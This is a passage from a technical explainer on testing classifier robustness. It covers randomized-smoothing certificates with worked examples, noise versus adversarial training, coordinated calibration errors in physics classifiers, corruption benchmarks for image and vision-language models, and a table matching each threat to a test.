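R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Cohen and colleagues prove this by finding the worst base classifier consistent with p, which has a flat boundary at a right angle to the perturbation. For this classifier, a perturbation of length L lowers the winner's share of the votes from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L/σ), which stays above one half as long as L is less than R. Because this is the worst case, the result needs no assumption about the network. It is also the best possible guarantee if the tester knows only p.

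The radius equals the distance from the half-space formula in the last section. It is a proven minimum distance to the vote's nearest error, but only an estimate for the tested network, whose nearest error could be closer.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so a tester estimates a lower bound on it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 draws to guess the most common class, then 100,000 new draws to find a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on its share. The second set has to be new because choosing the class and measuring its share on the same draws would tend to overestimate the share. If the bound on p is ½ or less, the procedure gives no certificate.

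### A worked certificate

Suppose someone builds a voting classifier from a tagger with 67 standardised features, using σ = 0.05. For one jet, all 1,000 draws in the second set agree. With 95% confidence, p is at least 0.05^(1/1,000), or about 0.997. Since Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75, the radius is 2.75 × 0.05, or about 0.137.

A sign step of ε = 0.01 has length 0.01 × √67 = 0.082, which is within the certified radius, so no step of that length in any direction can change the vote. A sign step of ε = 0.05 has length 0.41, which is outside the radius. The radius shrinks when the classifier labels some of the draws differently.

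| Disagreeing draws out of 1,000 | Lower bound on p | Radius | Largest sign step covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 | 0.137 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.983 | 0.106 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 0.937 | 0.077 | 0.009 |
| 200 | 0.778 | 0.038 | 0.005 |

More draws increase the radius only slowly. If 100,000 draws all agreed, the radius would rise from 0.137 to 0.20. Covering the step of 0.05 would take about 20 million billion agreeing draws at this σ. If σ were raised to 0.15, 1,000 agreeing draws would be enough, but fewer draws would probably agree at that noise level. The certificate covers only features that receive noise, so if the tester adds no noise to track counts, the guarantee doesn't hold against an attacker who can change them.

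### The guarantee belongs to the vote

The certificate applies to the vote over noise draws, not to the base classifier. Suppose the base classifier is wrong on a jet and on everything within 0.01 of it, but right everywhere else nearby. With 67 features and σ = 0.05, the noise typically has length 0.41 and practically never lands within 0.01 of the jet, so all the draws give the right answer and the vote gets the full certificate. But the base classifier, used on its own, gets this jet wrong even without any perturbation.

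A noise test on an ordinary classifier therefore doesn't establish σΦ⁻¹(p) as that classifier's guaranteed radius. To get the guarantee, the user has to replace the classifier with the vote, which requires extra computation on every input.

The base classifier also usually needs noise augmentation, because a network that wasn't trained on inputs as noisy as those in the vote may classify them badly. In one of the ImageNet experiments by Cohen and colleagues, with σ = 0.25, the vote classified 67% of photographs correctly and was certified correct within a radius of 0.5 on 49%. With σ = 1, it classified only 44% correctly and was certified correct within a radius of 3 on 12%. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. Predicting from 100 draws took only 0.15 seconds but gives no radius.

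A radius of 0.5 is small for a large photograph if every pixel can change. For a photograph with 224 × 224 pixels and three colours, it covers a sign step of only 0.0013, a third of one brightness level on the 0 to 255 scale. It does cover much bigger changes to a few pixels.

The certificate guarantees a decision, but the AUC depends on the order of scores. A related result, which Cohen and colleagues cite, covers scores between 0 and 1. If h(x) is the average score of x over Gaussian noise, a perturbation of length L changes Φ⁻¹(h(x)) by at most L/σ. An attacker who can change both a positive and a negative by L can't swap their order if their values of Φ⁻¹(h) differ by more than 2L/σ. For σ = 0.05 and a sign step of 0.01 on 67 features, the gap has to exceed 3.27. A positive with an average score of 0.95 and a negative with 0.05 are 3.29 apart, which is just enough. The share of pairs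 in which the positive scores higher by more than the required gap is a lower bound on the AUC of the averaged scores under attack, apart from the uncertainty in estimating the averages.

Researchers still use this theorem in 2026. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) notes that a base classifier gets larger certificates when it predicts more consistently under noise. The amount of computation needed for certification remains a concern, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) both look for ways to reduce it.

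Certified accuracy can also be much lower than the robustness measured under attack. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the method to detecting attacks on computer networks. The measured robustness was higher than the certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to the cautious Clopper–Pearson bound with only 200 draws. That is probably part of the reason, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because measured robustness leaves out inputs that the classifier got wrong without an attack, while certified accuracy counts them as failures. The attacks were also designed against a different model, so stronger attacks might narrow the gap.

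### Training for random and adversarial changes

Most developers will keep an ordinary classifier instead of a vote, so their practical choice is how to train it. *PRBench* compares 229 models on seven image datasets. Some were trained adversarially, and others were trained for probabilistic robustness, using methods such as noise augmentation. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong adversarial attacks, and the last two columns give average probabilistic robustness under uniform noise up to the stated size.

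| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Uniform noise augmentation | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% |

A model can pass a noise test and still fail an adversarial one. The ordinary network kept the right answer in almost 98% of draws with weak noise, but AutoAttack made it misclassify every image.

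Adversarial training improved both kinds of robustness, and Zhang and colleagues found the same in most of their comparisons. Noise augmentation kept almost all of the clean accuracy but gave no protection against AutoAttack. The hybrid method searches for and trains on adversarial perturbations surrounded by a large region of other errors. It gave a better balance, but each pass through the training data took 160 seconds, compared with 30 for adversarial training and 3 for noise augmentation.

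From these results, Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve probabilistic robustness. The noise columns make this look more convincing than it is, because they include only images that each model classified correctly without noise. They therefore leave out the mistakes on clean images, which adversarially trained models make more often.

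Multiplying by clean accuracy includes them again. With noise up to 0.03, the ordinary network is right on 92.6% of all noisy images, the noise-augmented one on 93.3% and the adversarially trained one on only 83.5%. With noise up to 0.12, the figures are 44.6%, 66.4% and 79.5%. A developer who expects only weak random noise would therefore do better with noise augmentation, or even ordinary training. Adversarial training is worth the loss of clean accuracy if the noise is strong or if someone may try to fool the classifier.

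## Errors that independent noise does not imitate

Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of 100 features. If every feature gets an independent error with standard deviation 0.1, most of the errors cancel, and the sum varies with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.1 = 1. If a badly calibrated instrument instead raises every feature by 0.1, the errors do not cancel and the sum rises by 10. A noise test with σ = 0.1 matches the size of each feature's error but understates the change in the score by a factor of ten.

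Many instruments fall between these two cases. If the 100 features come from ten sensors, and the ten features from each sensor share one error with standard deviation 0.1, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 10 × √10 ≈ 3.2.

The effect on the AUC also depends on which inputs share the error. In this table, the clean scores in each class are normally distributed with standard deviation 10, the class means are 20 apart, and the threshold is halfway between them.

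| Error in each of the 100 features | AUC | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.921 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Independent, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.920 | 16.0% | 84.0% |
| Same for all features of an input but new for each input, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.841 | 24.0% | 76.0% |
| +0.1 in every input | 0.921 | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| −0.1 in the positives only | 0.760 | 15.9% | 50.0% |

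A constant offset triples the false positive rate without changing the AUC, so a calibration test has to record both the true and false positive rates at the original threshold. The result in the last row could occur if most of the positives came from one hospital whose scanner reads low.

A calibration error that shifts features in different directions can do more harm than one that shifts them all upwards. In a linear model, a shared shift of δ changes the score by δ times the sum of the weights. If two features have weights 3 and −4, raising both by 0.1 lowers the score by only 0.1, but raising the first by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.7. A tester should therefore also shift groups of features separately, with one group for each sensor or calibration step.

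The repeat measurements used to estimate σ for a noise test can't reveal a constant offset. A thermometer that always reads 0.5 °C too high gives the same differences between repeats as an accurate one, because the offset cancels in the subtraction. To find the offset, the tester has to compare the instrument with a more accurate one or a known standard. If only the manufacturer's tolerance is available, the tester can run the classifier with the inputs shifted up by that tolerance, then down by it.

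### Calibration errors and noise in photon identification

Shared errors don't always harm real networks more than independent errors do. In *Enhancing Photon Identification with Neural Network Methods*, Frid and Barak (2025) tested both kinds on networks that identify photons in a particle detector. The networks distinguish single photons from neutral pions, which decay into two photons that often land so close together that they look like one. Each network's input is the energy recorded in a grid of detector cells.

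Frid and Barak compared an ordinary network with two variants. The soft-label variant was trained with labels between 0 and 1, instead of 0, for pions whose photons were very close together. The distance variant also learned to predict the distance between the two photons. They multiplied every cell's energy by the same factor to imitate a calibration error, and added independent Gaussian noise to every cell to imitate noisier electronics.

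The table gives the photon energy, in GeV, at which each network recognised 90% of photons with a false positive rate of 0.1%; lower values are better.

| Test data | Ordinary | Soft-label | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 79.3 | 74.0 | 74.5 |
| All energies 10% too low | 79.4 | 73.6 | 74.3 |
| All energies 10% too high | 84.2 | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Extra noise, σ = 10 MeV | 83.6 | 74.6 | 75.7 |
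| Extra noise, σ = 20 MeV | 89.4 | 78.5 | 85.8 |

Both variants got worse by 1.0 GeV when all energies were 10% too high, so the calibration test alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer one over the other. With the stronger noise, the soft-label variant got worse by 4.5 GeV and the distance variant by 11.3 GeV, slightly more than the ordinary network's 10.1 GeV. A developer who ran only the noise test would have missed that the distance variant is much less affected by calibration errors than the ordinary network is.

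Frid and Barak suggest that the networks tolerate calibration errors because they rely on the shape of the energy pattern, which stays the same when every cell changes by the same percentage. The two tests also affect empty cells differently, which probably matters. Most cells contain little or no energy, so multiplying by 1.1 leaves them nearly empty, while noise adds false signals to all of them.

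The simulated detector already had noise, with a different σ in each layer. The extra 20 MeV of noise raises the total σ from 13 to 24 MeV in the first layer but only from 34 to 39 MeV in the second, so the first layer may account for much of the damage.

This is good evidence that these networks respond differently to the two errors, but it only weakly supports the idea that soft labels protect against noise in general. Each version comes from a single training run, and small changes to the soft labels moved the result on unchanged data from 74.0 to as much as 90.0 GeV. The paper uses "AUC" to mean the area under a plot of the true positive rate against photon energy, not the area under the ROC curve.

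### Coordinated errors that ordinary checks miss

Physicists usually check a simulation by comparing the distribution of each feature with its distribution in real data, and sometimes they also compare the correlations between features. In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that would pass these checks and still harm a classifier.

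They started from projected gradient descent and added three restrictions:

- No feature could move by more than three times its measurement uncertainty. In the first two tasks, this uncertainty was 2% of the value for momenta and 0.1% for angles.
- A penalty discouraged changes to the histogram of each feature.
- Another penalty discouraged large changes, so that the errors in each feature looked like ordinary Gaussian fluctuations around zero.

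Within each collision, the changes still combine to push the network toward a wrong output. The table shows true positive rates for three tasks on simulated data, at a fixed false positive rate for each task.

| Task | Network | Clean AUC | AUC after the changes | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of top quarks or pairs of W bosons | Small dense network with 12 features | 0.842 | 0.815 | 60.0% → 58.0% |
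| Quark or gluon jets | Graph network with up to 50 tracks | 0.704 | 0.692 | 79.4% → 78.1% |
| Missing transverse energy above or below 60 GeV | Transformer with all tracks | 0.668 | 0.658 | 49.0% → 48.0% |

(Missing transverse energy is an imbalance in momentum that suggests an undetected particle escaped.)

The AUC fell by 0.027, 0.012 and 0.010, although the histograms and linear correlations stayed statistically unchanged. Most of the collisions that the networks newly misclassified had started close to the threshold.

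Flek and colleagues also trained a second classifier to tell clean collisions from changed ones. For the top-quark pairs, its AUC was 0.495, no better than guessing. But some difference must exist, because the original network's AUC can't fall unless the distribution of its scores changes in at least one class. If the scores are normally distributed and both classes shift equally, the original network's score should separate clean from changed top-quark pairs with an AUC of about 0.52. Physicists can look for such a shift by comparing the network's scores on real and simulated collisions, as Stein did for the jet taggers.

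Simple rules based on a few cut-offs, such as requiring more than two jets, lost at most 0.8 percentage points of their true positive rate. This comparison favours the rules because the changes targeted the networks. Changes chosen to move collisions across the cut-offs would probably lower the rules' true positive rate more.

Retraining on a mixture of clean and changed collisions recovered nearly all of the lost performance. But the changes in the test collisions had been calculated from the original network, so a new search against the retrained network might find other weaknesses.

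Flek and colleagues describe the result as an envelope for the possible error, not as an actual bias. The result also depends on the assumed uncertainties. In the third task, they allowed errors of 4% in one of the two momentum components perpendicular to the beam but only 0.1% in the other, to avoid distorting the momentum balance. A real detector is unlikely to measure one direction 40 times as precisely as the other.

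The up and down shifts used on the jet tagger are simpler than the method of Flek and colleagues but cover far fewer patterns of error. Anyone using that method should also run Gaussian noise with the same uncertainties, to see how much of the loss comes from coordination among the input errors.

### What training on noise does and doesn't improve

Fog and low contrast also change many pixels together. Ford and colleagues used the Inception v3 networks described earlier to test whether noise augmentation helps with such changes. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over the five severities, for corruptions added in memory.

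| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Low contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Noise augmentation helped most with noise, helped somewhat with blur and pixelation, and made fog and low contrast worse. (On the released JPEG files, the two networks did about equally well on fog and contrast, because compression hurt the ordinary one more.)

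A network can learn to reduce the effect of independent noise by averaging neighbouring pixels, as resizing does. But fog changes neighbouring pixels by similar amounts, so averaging doesn't remove it. Low contrast shrinks the real differences between an object and its background, and a network that has learned to ignore small differences as noise may ignore these too. The accuracy figures are consistent with this explanation but aren't a direct test of it.

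The effect was larger on CIFAR-10. Training with noise of up to σ = 0.1 raised the average accuracy over all corruptions from 76.3% to 81.2%, but lowered accuracy on low-contrast images from 92.2% to 58.9%. At the most severe contrast level, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 19.4%, where guessing would give 10%. Adversarial training also raised the average, but lowered accuracy on low-contrast images less, to 77.0%. Testers should therefore report accuracy on each corruption as well as the average.

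*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* reports benefits from training with Gaussian noise, random black and white pixels, and blur. In each case, the training and test images had the same kind of damage, so a model could do well on the test without being robust to other kinds.

Some training with noise does seem to help with other kinds of image degradation. Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024), in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, added loss terms that keep each class's internal features close together, separate the classes, and bring noisy images' features close to those of clean images in the same class. They report substantial gains on partly covered and lower-resolution images too, although they trained with only Gaussian noise. The tester has to measure whether a particular model has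 this wider robustness.

### Where Gaussian noise stands for current models

Several studies from 2026 test vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 models with publicly available weights on images altered in 49 ways, most of them at three severities. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images.

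| Image change | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, low | None (a gain of 0.1 to 0.2) |
| JPEG compression, high | 0.3 to 0.6 for two model families |
| Darkening, high | 1.6 on average |
| Shot noise, high | 5.1 to 12.9, depending on the family |
| Glass blur, low | 8.1 on average |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 on average |
| Upside-down image | 10.3 on average |
| Upsampling, high | 26 to 34, depending on the model |

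Upsampling is a form of resizing, and shot noise imitates random variation in the amount of light that reaches a sensor. The small gain from weak Gaussian noise is probably due to chance, because the test used only 869 questions. Gaussian noise is not among the five most harmful changes listed for any of the models, which is better evidence that it is now one of the easier tests.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models are more sensitive to changes in spatial structure than to noise or compression. The results for upsampling and glass blur support this, but those for upside-down images and inverted colours are harder to interpret because both changes can alter the right answer. If a question asks which object is on top or what colour a car is, a model that describes the changed image correctly will be marked wrong.

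A higher severity isn't always harder for the model. In the Qwen family, glass blur lowered scores by 7.0 points at low severity, 5.6 at medium and 4.1 at high. A tester who ran only the highest severity would have underestimated the problem.

Saxena and colleagues also measured accuracy without the image, which helps show whether a model is insensitive to it. Removing the image lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder reasoning questions. A model can therefore look robust on MMMU-Pro because it answers largely from the text. The smallest Qwen model lost 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro without the image, and its average score across all the image changes was slightly higher than its score on the original images.

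Stronger commercial models also handle moderate noise well. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, asked eight models to describe scientific charts and scored the descriptions from 0 to 100. The noise had σ = 25, about a tenth of the brightness range.

| Model | Original | Noise | Low contrast | Rotated by 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 87.0 | 70.2 |
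| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 90.2 | 85.1 | 72.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.4 | 81.0 | 75.9 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.1 | 62.2 | 61.5 | 49.8 |

Tilting a chart by 15° lowered scores far more than noise did, although a person could still read the tilted chart easily. Differences of a few points are less reliable, because the original scores cover all 250 charts and the others cover only 100 of them.

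Strong noise can still be a hard test. In the CLIP tests in *SwordBench*, only Gaussian noise and shot noise lowered accuracy consistently across versions of the model. The studies set their severities differently, so "high" noise in one may be "medium" in another. Together they suggest that accuracy under weak Gaussian noise is no longer a good guide to how a current image model will handle other changes, though strong noise still reveals differences between some models.

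### Choosing further tests

A corruption suite can be small. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) uses five corruptions (blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, overexposure and underexposure) at three severities each, which takes 15 extra passes over the test set. The random seed for the noise depends on the image and the severity, so every model gets the same noisy images. Given the results above, a tester should probably add resizing and small rotations, along with any processing images will go through in real use.

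Passing a corruption suite doesn't guarantee good results on data from a new source. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its image model was the most robust of the compared models on ImageNet-C, but another model did slightly better on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Images also carry traces of the equipment that made them, which is probably one difficulty. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which traces of how an image was taken and processed could affect a model's predictions more than the image's content did. No list of artificial corruptions is likely to include all such traces, so the tester needs real labelled data from the new source.

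If someone may try to fool the classifier, the right test depends on what they can access. An attacker who has the model can calculate gradients. One who can only submit inputs and see scores can make a small random change, keep it if the score moves in the desired direction, and repeat. If the system returns only a class, the attacker can start from an input that is already misclassified and gradually move it towards the input they want misclassified.

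Query-based attacks take more computation than gradient attacks because each query provides little information. Testing 500 inputs with 5,000 queries each takes 2.5 million passes through the model, while a 20-step gradient attack on the same inputs takes 10,000 forward and backward passes. A tester who has the model should usually run both, since a query-based attack can succeed where hidden gradients make a gradient attack fail.

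| Error or threat | Test | Cost | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensor noise | Gaussian noise with measured σ | One pass over the test set per draw | The classifier tolerates this noise at the tested σ |
| Calibration error | Shift or rescale related features together, in both directions, keeping the original threshold | Two passes per group of features, plus a comparison with a reference instrument | The tested offsets do little harm, but other patterns might |
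| Errors that features partly share | Noise with the measured correlations | One pass per draw, plus enough repeat data to estimate the correlations | Typical errors of this kind do little harm |
| Unknown coordinated error within measurement uncertainties | Gradient search with a limit for each feature, as in Flek and colleagues | About 15 to 20 forward and backward passes per input | The search found no serious weakness within the assumed uncertainties |
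| Attacker who has the model | Several gradient attacks, limited to the changes the attacker could make | Tens to thousands of forward and backward passes per input | These attacks failed at the tested size, but a stronger one may succeed |
| Attacker who can only submit inputs | Query-based attacks, and attacks copied from a similar model | Often thousands of passes per input | The tested methods failed within this number of queries |
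| Blur, fog, compression or resizing | Corruption suite at several severities, with separate results for each corruption | 15 passes for a small suite, 75 for ImageNet-C | The classifier handles the corruptions on the list, if it didn't train on them specifically |
| New hospital, sensor or population | Labelled data from the new source, with the original threshold | Collecting and labelling the data, often the largest cost of all | The classifier works on that source, within the uncertainty of the sample |
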